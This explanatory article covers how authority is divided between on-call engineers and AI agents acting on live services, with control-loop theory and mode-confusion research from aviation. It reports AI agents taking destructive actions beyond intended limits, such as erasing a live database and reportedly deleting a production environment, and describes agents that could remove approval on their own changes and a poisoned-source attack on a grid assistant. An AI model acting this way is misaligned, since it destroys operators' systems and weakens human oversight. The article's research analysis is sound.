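# Unclear division of authority between human operators and AI agents working the same task

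## People and AI agents working on the same system

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through tools, rather than only giving advice. Companies now run these agents on live systems that human engineers also operate, especially web services, so a person and an agent can change the same thing within minutes of each other. If nobody has settled which of them may take a given action, or which is in control at a given moment, each can act on a wrong idea of what the other is doing. The problem predates AI agents, and much of the evidence comes from pilots, who have shared control with automation for decades, and from ships' officers and drivers, who have done so more recently.

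### The control loop

Engineers who study accidents describe many systems with one diagram, the control loop. In the version that Leveson and Thomas (2018) give in their handbook on hazard analysis, a controller is a person or machine that observes a process and acts on it. This controlled process might be an aircraft, a power grid or a web service. The controller's commands are called control actions, and the information that comes back is called feedback. Feedback informs the controller's process model, which is its beliefs about the state of the process and anything else that bears on the decision, including other controllers. The controller chooses its actions based on this model, even when the model is wrong. For example, a driver who believes the car is in Park when it is in Reverse will reasonably take a foot off the brake.

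Leveson and Thomas use the wheel brakes of an airliner as their worked example. The flight crew can brake by pressing the pedals. A computer, the brake system control unit, can also brake automatically on landing or after a rejected takeoff, if the crew have set it to, and it pulses the brakes when the wheels skid. Leveson and Thomas first list each controller's responsibilities, then work out what information it needs to carry them out and what feedback would provide that information. The control unit has to detect that the aircraft has landed, so it needs a signal from switches that register weight on the wheels. The crew have to take over by hand if the unit malfunctions, so they need feedback about the unit's faults as well as about the brakes.

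### Supervisory and peer arrangements

In Leveson and Thomas's diagrams, vertical position shows authority. Each controller can command whatever is below it and is subject to whatever is above it, so the crew appear above the control unit, which appears above the brakes. But the diagrams can also include several controllers at the same level that act on one process without controlling each other.

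The two layouts match two ways of pairing a person with a machine. In a supervisory arrangement, the person sets goals, watches and intervenes, while the machine acts. In a peer arrangement, both act directly on the process. The airliner's brakes have elements of both, since the crew configure the control unit and can disable it, but also have their own pedals.

The parties have to keep track of quite different things when one supervises the other than when they work as peers. A supervisor needs to know the state of the process, what the machine is set to do, and whether the machine is working. The machine needs to know little about the supervisor beyond the latest instruction. Peers each need to know what the other is doing, because the process changes with the original fault and with both parties' actions, and feedback from the process does not always separate these causes. For example,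 a server that has just restarted looks much the same whoever restarted it. Peers therefore need some channel between them besides the process itself, which Leveson and Thomas would draw as a horizontal arrow.

A person and an agent can also shift from one arrangement to the other without anyone deciding to. If an engineer has been watching an agent work and then opens a terminal and types a command, supervision has become a peer arrangement.

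### On-call work

People and AI agents now work on the same system most visibly in online services. A company that runs such a service keeps an engineer on call, whom an automatic alarm can summon at any hour. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes all operations work as taking control actions to keep a system healthy, so control-loop terms apply naturally here.

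*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a period in which a service violates or credibly threatens one of its operating objectives, such as a limit on slow responses. It divides the response into six stages: detecting the abnormal behaviour, triaging it (grouping related alerts, judging the severity and finding the owner), locating the faulty part, diagnosing the mechanism, mitigating the harm and learning from the case. Mitigating the harm can leave the cause in place. In the paper's example, a new release of a payment service keeps too many objects in memory, payments slow down, and the checkout page retries them, which adds more traffic. Restarting one copy of the program may reduce the delays for a while, whereas rolling back to the previous release removes the cause.

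The engineer receives a stream of alerts, many of them redundant, and has to work out whether anything is really wrong, which symptoms belong together and what changed recently. The available actions are fairly standard. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate live services, gave its agents roughly the same actions an engineer has: restarting a component, adding or removing copies of it, rolling back a release, changing the configuration, flipping feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) and patching the source code. Many teams write the usual procedures down in documents called runbooks.

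Teams take on-call duty in shifts. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, says he is lucky because his London team hands over to the American West Coast at 6 p.m. On a smaller team, perhaps four people cover every hour of the week, and the same person may get up at 3 a.m. for one fault and at 4:30 for another.

### What agents do in incidents at the end of 2026

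Much of what an agent does on a shared system is reading. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes a Sunday night on the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. At 2:33 a.m. an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling midway. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session for it. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the ticket held a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem, with evidence and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read it, decided what to do, and typed one sentence. The agent reaches the team's cloud accounts through read-only credentials, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Kiro's makers are describing their own product on a night that went well, but it is clear enough that the agent investigates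 and a person decides.

In *Shift-AI*, João Aires describes a similar division at Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's software company. The agent first searches recent deployments, logs and past incidents, then gives people a ranked list of hypotheses. People decide whether to move from analysis to mitigation, and later from mitigation to resolution. So far, the team has used its agents only to find causes. One agent produced a plausible analysis of the wrong service because the fault was in a newly added dependency that nobody had told it about.

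AI agents start work on an incident before human operators do. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed a team of eight Amazon Web Services engineers, who took weekly turns on call, through 232 incidents. The team told its engineers that they remained the decision-makers. The agent's first comment appeared on the ticket after a median of 36 seconds. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have long since replaced, but its speed is still relevant. Palcuie describes reaching his computer five to ten minutes after a page, and by then an agent may have finished a first round of work.

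Palcuie divides incident response into observing, orienting (forming a picture of what the observations mean), deciding and acting, and he calls Claude superhuman at observing. One New Year's Eve he asked it about a rise in server errors. It traced them to requests that contained exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending such requests, then found some 4,000 accounts created in the same pattern, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report and stopped there. Claude was worse at orienting. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache that lets them avoid reprocessing long prompts, requests and errors rise together, and Claude kept mistaking this for a shortage of capacity, though he had corrected it six or seven times. He says that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents, and that on his team the human and the AI both take part in the response.

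AI agents' scores on fault-repair tests can go out of date quickly. SREGym-Lite is a set of 17 faults in live test systems, and an agent passes only if it both identifies the cause and repairs the system. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score with Claude Sonnet 5 was 45.1%, and that by October 2026 agents running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 100%. (They work for Cognition, which sells Devin Oncall and ran its own product's tests.) Keeping a service running through repeated faults looks harder. Tian and colleagues injected about sixty faults into a running service over an hour, several at a time, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often found the faults but almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. One of the two models in those runs was Kimi K2.5, so the result is weak evidence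 about the strongest agents available now, but it does suggest that handling overlapping incidents is a different job from handling a single one.

Some large companies already let AI agents change production systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google agent called AI Operator that responds first to production alerts. For critical operations, it proposes a remedy and acts only if a human engineer accepts it. For minor incidents, it acts alone, waits to see whether the alert clears, and tries something else if it does not. The on-call engineer can follow its reasoning on screen and redirect it at any step. Google says the agent has run on thousands of incidents.

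*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a network operations system at Microsoft Azure that splits the work among four agents. An intake agent classifies the incident and checks whether the system can handle it. A planning agent writes a plan with success criteria and conditions for aborting. An execution agent locks the network devices and applies the changes. A verification agent then checks the devices' health and triggers a rollback if the repair has failed. The agents' freedom to act depends on which of five levels of autonomy applies. At the first four levels, respectively, they suggest actions, act with prior approval, act with later review, and act without human involvement in approved categories of incident. The fifth level lets an agent revise its own procedures. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds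 by itself, in minutes where people took hours. These are the operator's own figures, and engineers still handle unusual failures.

Google has a similar scale of levels. At every level of both scales, each job (investigating, approving, carrying out the change) belongs either to the human or to the automation, so neither scale covers an engineer and an agent changing the system at the same time. Google's engineers have evidently considered this case, because the gateway through which its agents act first checks for concurrent actions, but the levels describe only supervision.

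Vendors describe agents that handle more of the response themselves. Cognition says that Devin handles thousands of production alerts a day, and that at one customer it often fixes medium-severity problems before paging an engineer. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that take an alert as far as a proposed code change with no routine human involvement. In December 2026, NeuBird launched a product in which, according to the company, an agent acts as incident commander, the role that directs the response, and brings people in when it needs their judgment. Stevens (2026) relays the company's account in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, which is coverage from a conference where the outlet was a paid media partner.

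Published research is well behind such claims. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change the service they work on. Neither of those two has evidence from a controlled comparison in production. Engineers still disagree about whether agents should have write access at all, and about whether agents should be the first to handle every alarm, as in one proposal that Hochstein discusses. Some companies have gone ahead anyway, and the peer arrangement is already possible on their systems.

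### An alarm at 2 a.m.

In an invented example, a web service runs on ten identical servers, and a load balancer spreads users' requests among them. All ten servers read from and write to one main database. A standby database keeps a copy and can take over if somebody orders the switch, which engineers call a failover.

At 2 a.m. the share of failed requests crosses a threshold, triggering an alarm that pages the on-call engineer, who is asleep, and starts a session of the company's AI agent. Within a minute the agent is reading logs. About eight minutes later the engineer is reading the same logs. Each can restart a server or take it out of service, add servers, roll back the latest release, change settings and order a failover. The engineer types commands and the agent calls tools, but the effects are the same. The company has written no rule about which of them does what, and neither needs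 the other's permission.

In control-loop terms, the service is the controlled process, and it has two peer controllers. Both get their feedback from the same graphs and logs. Each has its own process model, part of which concerns the other controller. Each can find out what the other has done mainly from the incident ticket, if the other wrote it down.

Unclear authority can cause several kinds of failure. Mode confusion occurs when the engineer acts as if the agent is in one mode, such as read-only, when it is in another. A missed handoff occurs when one party gives up control and the other does not take it, or takes it without the knowledge needed to use it. A duplicated action is one that both parties carry out when the service needed it only once. An omitted action is one that the service needed but each party left to the other. Cancelling actions occur when one party undoes what the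 other has just done.

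## What authority is and how it can be divided

Authority is the recognised right to take a given control action. In the 2 a.m. example, a restart command works whether the engineer or the agent sends it. But the right to send it depends on what the company and its staff accept, and they have never settled which of the two has that right.

### Authority, permission, ability, control and responsibility

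Permission, ability, control and responsibility are easy to mistake for authority. An account has technical permission for an action if the computer will carry it out when the account requests it. Ability means having the skill, information, time and tools to see what the situation needs, choose an action and carry it out. Control means actual influence over what the process does. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome.

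A party can have permission without authority. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He meant the agent only to clear away duplicates, but its access also covered the live database. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete and erased it, along with a database of several years' course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes.

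In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the driver could have authority without ability. In an emergency that left the driver no time to react, the car's automation could take over, but the driver kept the right to override it. The engineers knowingly accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

A person can also have authority without actually controlling the outcome. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical AI assistant that advises the operator of an electricity grid. An attacker has tampered with a source the assistant uses, so it recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator accepts the recommendation because they are tired of alerts and short of time. The attacker has largely determined what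 happens, even though the operator had all the authority.

A proposed design for electric aircraft that take off vertically would separate authority from responsibility. Such aircraft can be hard to control as they move from flying on their wings to hovering on their rotors, so engineers have suggested an automatic hover mode. The automation would do the flying while the pilot remained responsible for the flight.

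The other pairs can separate too, as these cases from the 2 a.m. outage show.

| What comes apart | Case |
|---|---|
| Permission without ability | The agent's account can order a failover, but nothing the agent can read shows whether the standby database is up to date. |
| Permission without control | The engineer's account can change anything, but the engineer is asleep. |
| Permission without responsibility | A former employee's account, which nobody closed, can still change the load balancer. |
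| Ability without control | The agent has found the right repair and is waiting for approval while requests keep failing. |
| Responsibility without ability | The engineer answers for a database that only a colleague on holiday understands. |
| Control without responsibility | The agent rolls back a release, and the engineer has to explain the consequences in the morning. |

### How they should match

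Research on automated vehicles has produced the rule that no party should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. It is unwise to give authority to a party that cannot use it well, and unfair to blame people for things they had no right or means to change. Ability includes any help a party can call on, so an engineer who cannot repair a database still has the ability to get it repaired if a specialist is available.

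The 2 a.m. example breaks this rule in the first eight minutes. The engineer may have full authority over the service during that time but has hardly any ability to act, being asleep or on the way to a computer. If the agent makes the outage worse in that time, it would be fairer to blame whoever decided what the agent could do unattended.

Someone other than the agent always has to answer for the result, since software cannot be accountable in the way a person or a company can. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, uses the term "authority–responsibility mismatch" for cases where one party has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible party then has the extra task of monitoring the other.

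That extra task is hard to do well. Neogi and colleagues report a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University in which five electric drones made 60 flights in a day to deliver cookies. One drone had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers compared several forms of monitoring. None was perfect, and accuracy varied greatly with when the monitoring took place and how information was spread across the team. Monitoring also added to everyone's workload, and as the workload rose, checks were delayed until they were too late to help.

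The agents were simulated, so the results cannot show how attentive real people would be. But the simulation's problems with timing, workload and missing information would affect any monitor. Neogi and colleagues also point out that a missed check usually goes unnoticed while all is well, whereas a delayed task has immediate consequences. For example, an on-call engineer who stops reading the agent's log for ten minutes will see no difference on most nights.

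### Ways to divide authority

The simplest division is by function. The agent might manage the ten servers while the engineer manages the database. This makes it clear which actions belong to whom, but a fault in one part can affect the other. A slow database makes the servers look overloaded, and the agent may respond by adding servers, which send the database even more queries.

Authority can also be divided by class of action, most often between reading (looking at the system) and writing (changing it). Somarouthu says Kiro's team finds this line convenient because reads are safe and an agent can run many of them in parallel, while the few remaining actions can be put behind a gate. A finer line separates reversible changes from irreversible ones, but it is harder to draw because reversibility depends on the state of the service. On a quiet night, it is easy to take one of ten servers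 out of use and put it back. If the other nine are already near their limit, the extra load may bring them down before anyone can restore the tenth.

A company can also divide authority by approval level, where one party carries out the action and the other has a say in whether it happens. The autonomy scales at Microsoft Azure and Google work this way, and the same repair may need prior approval in one kind of incident but not in another. Sometimes the individual engineer sets the level. Nolan notes that Claude Code users can specify which actions need their permission, and that some prefer to let the agent decide more on its own, partly to save time.

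The remaining two ways are to take turns and to act at the same time. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer known for his work on the remote control of robots, called these trading and sharing control. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on automation, defined both terms for a single function. In sharing, the person and the computer work on the function simultaneously. In trading, only one of them performs it at any given time, and they switch from time to time. Power steering shares control, because the motor adds its force to the driver's. Cruise control trades control of the car's speed whenever the driver switches it on or off.

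An engineer and an agent repairing the same web service share control of it, but nothing combines their actions the way power steering combines the driver's force and the motor's into one movement of the wheels. If one sends a restart and the other a rollback, the service carries out both in whatever order they arrive.

In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) treat shared, transferred and dynamic authority as separate patterns that a safety analysis has to address. They also distinguish prescribed, dynamic and ad hoc roles. They collected 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found more of these complex patterns in systems not yet in service than in systems already in use. They say the sample is not representative, but the finding suggests that aviation's long experience with autopilots includes rather little experience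 of people and machines working as peers.

Somebody needs the authority to change whichever division a company chooses. In HAVEit, the driver could normally switch between levels of automation, while the car could only propose a switch. But the car could raise the level itself in a few situations, such as when it had to brake in an emergency or when the driver ignored repeated requests to take over.

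### Four defects

In the 2024 doctoral thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin names four sources of trouble with authority in teams: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. Kopeikin also develops a method for finding such problems in advance.

An authority gap exists when neither party is entitled to take a needed action, or when each leaves it to the other. Suppose the company forbids the agent to order a failover and allows the engineer to order one only with a database specialist's consent. If the specialist is on a flight and cannot be reached, neither the agent nor the engineer is authorized to switch to the standby, even though both may have the technical permission to do it.

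An authority overlap is an action that both parties may take, with no rule for which of them should take it. Almost every action in the 2 a.m. example is an overlap. Letting two parties take the same action is often sensible, as with the airliner's brakes, where the crew's pedals back up the control unit. It becomes a defect when nothing determines who should act.

A transfer of authority goes wrong when the two parties disagree about whether it has happened, or when the new holder lacks the knowledge to use it. For example, the agent may write in the ticket that it is escalating to the engineer, then stop work, while the engineer is still waiting for it to finish.

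A mismatch occurs when one party acts and another is accountable for the outcome, a split that Neogi and colleagues describe. Because an agent cannot be accountable for anything, a company that lets agents act can reduce this mismatch but never remove it.

Fixing one defect can easily cause another. If the company ends the overlap by forbidding the agent to restart servers, it creates a gap in the minutes before the engineer arrives. Letting both parties order a failover closes the gap but creates a new overlap, over a much more dangerous action.

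### Authority over the rules

In software delivery, a further question is whether an agent may change the rules that limit it. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority for agents that work in delivery pipelines, the automated sequences that build, test and release each change to a program. Data-plane authority covers local actions within one run of the pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline's configuration, its deployment policies and the gates where somebody must approve a change. An agent with control-plane authority could, for instance, remove the requirement that somebody approve its own patches before they reach the live service.

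None of the systems that Barnes and colleagues examined gives an agent control-plane authority without human approval. They chose examples from research and vendor documentation and did not review the field systematically, so there may be exceptions. Azure's network system looks close to an exception because its fifth level of autonomy lets an agent revise its own procedures, though it repairs networks rather than releasing software.

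Barnes and colleagues worry that agents may acquire this authority gradually. A company that lets an agent write patches may later let it edit the pipeline's workflow, and then the thresholds for deployment. Each extension looks justified, but together they can shift control over releases from human reviewers to the agent without anyone deciding to do so. The agents' own design offers little protection, because safety in these systems comes mainly from the permissions, policies and approval steps around the agents.

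Barnes and colleagues warn that if it is unclear whether the agent or the on-call engineer may act during an incident, the repair can be delayed or the two can work against each other. This is the problem in the 2 a.m. example, but they give it only one sentence in a list of research needs and offer no case or measurement to support it. They add that little research examines how developers interpret or override the decisions of such systems.

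### Whether agents should only read during incidents

Some engineers would avoid the ambiguity by giving agents no power to change anything during an incident. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies incidents, argues for read-only access. She considered an exception for trivial or low-risk situations but dropped it because she thinks any write access powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too. She says incidents are confusing enough without "having to unwind a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed".

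Her proposal would also keep the engineer and the agent from repeating or undoing each other's changes, because only the engineer could change the service.

The main argument for letting agents act is that it saves time. Customers may be without the service for the five to ten minutes that an engineer like Palcuie needs to reach a computer, and Malik's figures for Azure suggest that the saving can be much larger. Google already lets its agent act alone on minor incidents, which is roughly the exception that Long dropped. Some actions also seem useful without being very dangerous. For example, restarting one of ten servers on a quiet night may fix the problem, and does little harm if it doesn't.

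Read-only access also leaves the agent with a good deal of influence, as with the assistant in Thapa and colleagues' grid example, which only gave advice. Long raises a similar worry, citing a conference talk that argued that AI's bad predictions harm people's performance much more than its good ones help. She also finds that evaluating a large block of AI text during an incident takes more effort than judging a colleague's terse remark.

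Neither side has a controlled comparison. Long is giving her professional judgement, and Azure's figures come from Azure itself. Long's argument is most convincing when people are already investigating a fault that nobody yet understands, because an unexpected change alters the evidence they are using. It is weaker for the minutes before anyone arrives, because a change made then can't confuse an investigation in progress.

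A company could therefore let the agent take a few listed actions until an engineer joins, and restrict it to reading after that. This would be a form of bounded deployment, Thapa and colleagues' term for having an AI system work within narrow permissions, with ways to roll back its changes and points at which a person must approve. But authority would pass from the agent to the engineer during the incident, and both would have to notice.

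### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an AWS service went down after engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes to it. The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* describes both accounts. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention and that the outage was foreseeable.

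Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the disruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The company says the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

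The two accounts are largely compatible on how the agent got its access. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* cites employees who said that the company treats its AI tools as part of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's reply that Kiro requests authorisation by default but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

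Amazon's phrase implies that the employee's account could do more than the company intended. The account's permissions therefore exceeded the employee's authority before the agent did anything, and Kiro received those same permissions. Whether Kiro had any authority to delete the environment depends on whether the engineer approved that step or had let the agent proceed without asking, and neither account of the incident settles this. If the engineer approved it, a person made the decision, perhaps without the right to make it; otherwise, nobody with authority decided on the deletion.

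Responsibility is clearer, at least by Amazon's account, which attributes the outage to the user. If, as the press reported, the agent chose the action, then authority and responsibility were mismatched in the way Neogi and colleagues describe, and with no second approval, nobody was required to check the action. Neither account describes a person and an agent working against each other, so the outage is not evidence about overlaps or actions that cancel each other out.

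When Amazon called the outage user error, not AI error, it assigned responsibility but did not explain who was entitled to delete a live environment. Knowing who had that authority is probably more useful for preventing another outage. Amazon's remedy does address authority, because the company now requires peer review for production access.

Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but excess permission is probably more dangerous when an agent inherits it. An engineer who discovers that an account can delete a live environment will usually know that colleagues would object to deleting it, while an agent may not know this unless somebody has told it.

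AWS has since begun to offer an alternative to inherited access. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed separate identities for agents in December 2026, with rule checks on them. A separate identity could give an agent less access than the engineer who runs it, provided the company using the agent has worked out which actions it may take.

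## Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes how automation responds to the same input or situation. The agent in the 2 a.m. example might have three modes: read only, ask before acting, and act alone. Mode confusion is acting on a false belief about the current mode.

Suppose the engineer believes the agent has to ask before changing anything, but a colleague switched it to acting alone that afternoon. The engineer tells it to move to the standby database if the main one looks bad and expects a proposal in reply, but the agent orders the failover. The engineer's reliance on a false belief about the mode is mode confusion. The instruction is a mode error, which Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. If the engineer had only asked for a summary of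 the logs, they would have been confused but made no error, because that request is harmless in every mode.

An automation surprise is the moment when the person discovers that something is wrong, which can be long after the error. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), pilots generally discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays that show what the automation is doing. For example, they notice that the aircraft has flown through an altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

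Mode confusion is also different from not knowing how the machine works, as when an engineer has never heard that the agent can act alone. Such ignorance often leads to mode confusion, since people who don't know what makes a machine change modes will eventually be wrong about which mode it is in. But people who fully understand the machine can also be wrong about its mode.

### Two state machines

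A state machine is a list of states with a rule for which state follows each event. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes the automation with one state machine and the operator's mental model of it (the part of the process model that concerns the automation) with another. Both receive the same events, such as a button press or the aircraft's arrival at a chosen altitude.

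The mental model is usually simpler than the machine, so comparing them requires a translation, α, which gives the operator's equivalent of each machine state. Let δ(s, e) be the state that the machine enters from state s after event e, and let μ(m, e) be the state that an operator who believes m expects after the same event. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of events leads to a machine state s and a belief m where, for some next event e,

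α(δ(s, e)) ≠ μ(m, e).

In mode confusion, the next event can have a result that the operator does not expect. As long as this never happens, the operator can safely ignore details of the machine's state. For example, a driver can ignore which gear an automatic gearbox is in, provided the car still does what the driver predicts.

### A cruise control on a wet night

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analyse an incident that happened to Degani. He was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the gas pedal to go at 60. About ten miles later he reached his exit, having forgotten about the cruise control. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill to a curve into a busy intersection, so he took his foot off the pedal to slow down. Just below 40 the cruise control cut in,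 the car surged, and he lost control as it entered the intersection, which was luckily empty.

Andre and Degani divide the system into five levels.

| Level | Cruise control | What sets the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | The driver |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | The driver |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored but not engaged | The driver |
| 4 | Engaged, with the driver overriding it | The driver |
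| 5 | Engaged and active | The cruise control |

When Degani turned on the cruise control, it went from level 1 to level 2, and when he set the speed, it went straight to level 5. Pressing the gas pedal moved it to level 4, where it stayed for ten miles while he believed he was driving without it. If he had been, the car would have kept slowing on the ramp. But at level 4 the car slows only to the stored speed, and the cruise control then returns to level 5 automatically. Touching the brake would have moved the cruise control to level 3, where it does nothing until the driver presses "resume".

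The change from level 4 to level 5 is the only one the driver does not make. The driver also cannot foresee it from the controls, which look the same at level 4 as at level 2, and this car had no indicator showing that the cruise control was engaged. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system could not tell what would happen next.

Their conclusion assumes that the driver should not need to remember past actions. A driver who remembered setting the speed would have been fine. The assumption seems reasonable as a design standard, since people forget things over ten miles and an indicator light is cheap. In terms of the two state machines, Degani may have had all the right rules, but his belief had slipped from level 4 to something like level 2.

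### Searching for confusion by computer

Rushby and colleagues studied a case in which the pilot probably remembered everything but had a rule wrong. The case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. The autopilot had several climb modes and a separate capture setting, which made the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude. Close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling mode and turned the capture setting off, because the levelling mode would now stop the climb.

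One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered the levelling mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to raise the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet per minute. Earlier in the climb this would have changed only the rate, but now it also took the autopilot out of the levelling mode. The capture setting was already off, so the autopilot would no longer level off at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," said the captain, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture setting had in fact armed, so the captain noticed the problem but misidentified its cause.

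The essential steps are as follows, with a plausible mental model in the last column.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climbing, capture off | Will not level off |
| Pilot turns capture on | Climbing, capture on | Will level off |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling, capture off | Will level off |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | Climbing, capture off | Will level off |

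In the third row, the pilot still correctly expects the aircraft to level off but is already wrong about what changing the rate of climb would do. The mismatch becomes visible in the fourth row.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how a computer can find this sequence. Model checking explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated condition always holds. Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether capture is on, and adds a third for whether the pilot believes the aircraft will level off. Each event is a rule that changes some of these variables. The condition is that the pilot believes the aircraft will level off exactly when capture is on or the autopilot is in its levelling mode. Stanford's Murphi program then applies the rules in different orders until it reaches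 a state where the condition fails or has covered every case.

The description takes a few dozen lines, and Murphi found the captain's sequence in a fraction of a second. That problem was already known, but Murphi also found a new surprise in a version of the design intended to correct it, and another after a further change. An earlier analysis by hand had identified the automatic switch to the levelling mode as a danger but did not report the surprise in the corrected design.

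The usual alternative is to have test pilots fly a simulator. Their behavior is more realistic than that of a three-variable model of a pilot, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware that searching all of a simplified model generally finds more faults than testing part of the real system, and he proposes using both methods.

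The method can reveal faults but can't show that a design has none, because its results depend on the mental model the analyst supplies. Nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby takes a plausible one from training material or from what a reasonable person would expect. He says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot, because he meant only to explain the approach. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applies the method to a driving system and reports 23 transitions with more than one possible outcome, all due to three ambiguities in the specification.

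### What produces the disagreement

A crash at Bangalore in 1990 had several causes. In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot unknowingly put the aircraft into a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending, regardless of any altitude limits programmed earlier. One way to enter the mode is to select a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

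The effect of selecting a lower altitude therefore depended on a state that the pilot had not chosen. Everyday devices have the same weakness. Andre and Degani describe a multi-device remote control whose mute button does not mute the television if the user last pressed the button for the video recorder.

More modes create more opportunities for mode confusion. Sarter and Woods studied a flight management system, which can fly a programmed route automatically. It gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, and they had to know how each worked, when to use it and how it interacted with the others.

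Uncommanded mode changes make mode confusion worse because the operator has done nothing that would prompt a check. The system may change modes when the aircraft reaches a target, or to protect it from an unsafe instruction. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb and the airspeed leaves its target range, the system abandons the requested rate and switches to a different climb mode. Designers can't simply remove such changes, because the protection is useful. A second operator can cause a similar problem by changing a mode without telling the first, as the engineer's colleague did that afternoon.

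Weak displays prevent people from correcting a wrong belief. In one cockpit, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, where the two looked almost the same. A pilot had to check a separate indication to know whether the number meant 2,500 feet per minute or 2.5 degrees.

Sarter and Woods suggest having fewer modes, training pilots on the transitions between them, and displaying what the automation will do next as well as what it is doing now. They also suggest signalling changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often busy. Another option is to require every team member, human or machine, to agree to each input before it takes effect. Sarter and Woods doubt this is sensible for all inputs, because automation is supposed to save work. Requiring agreement only for mode changes would take much less work, and might suit a team that shares one agent.

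### Studies of airline pilots

Sarter and Woods used three methods to study Boeing 737-300 pilots, one of which was a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline. It asked for specific occasions when the flight management system had surprised them, and 135 replied. The replies included 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes and 38 about how the system calculated a climb or descent. Another 54 concerned rejected data entries rather than modes. These rejections happened mostly because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software.

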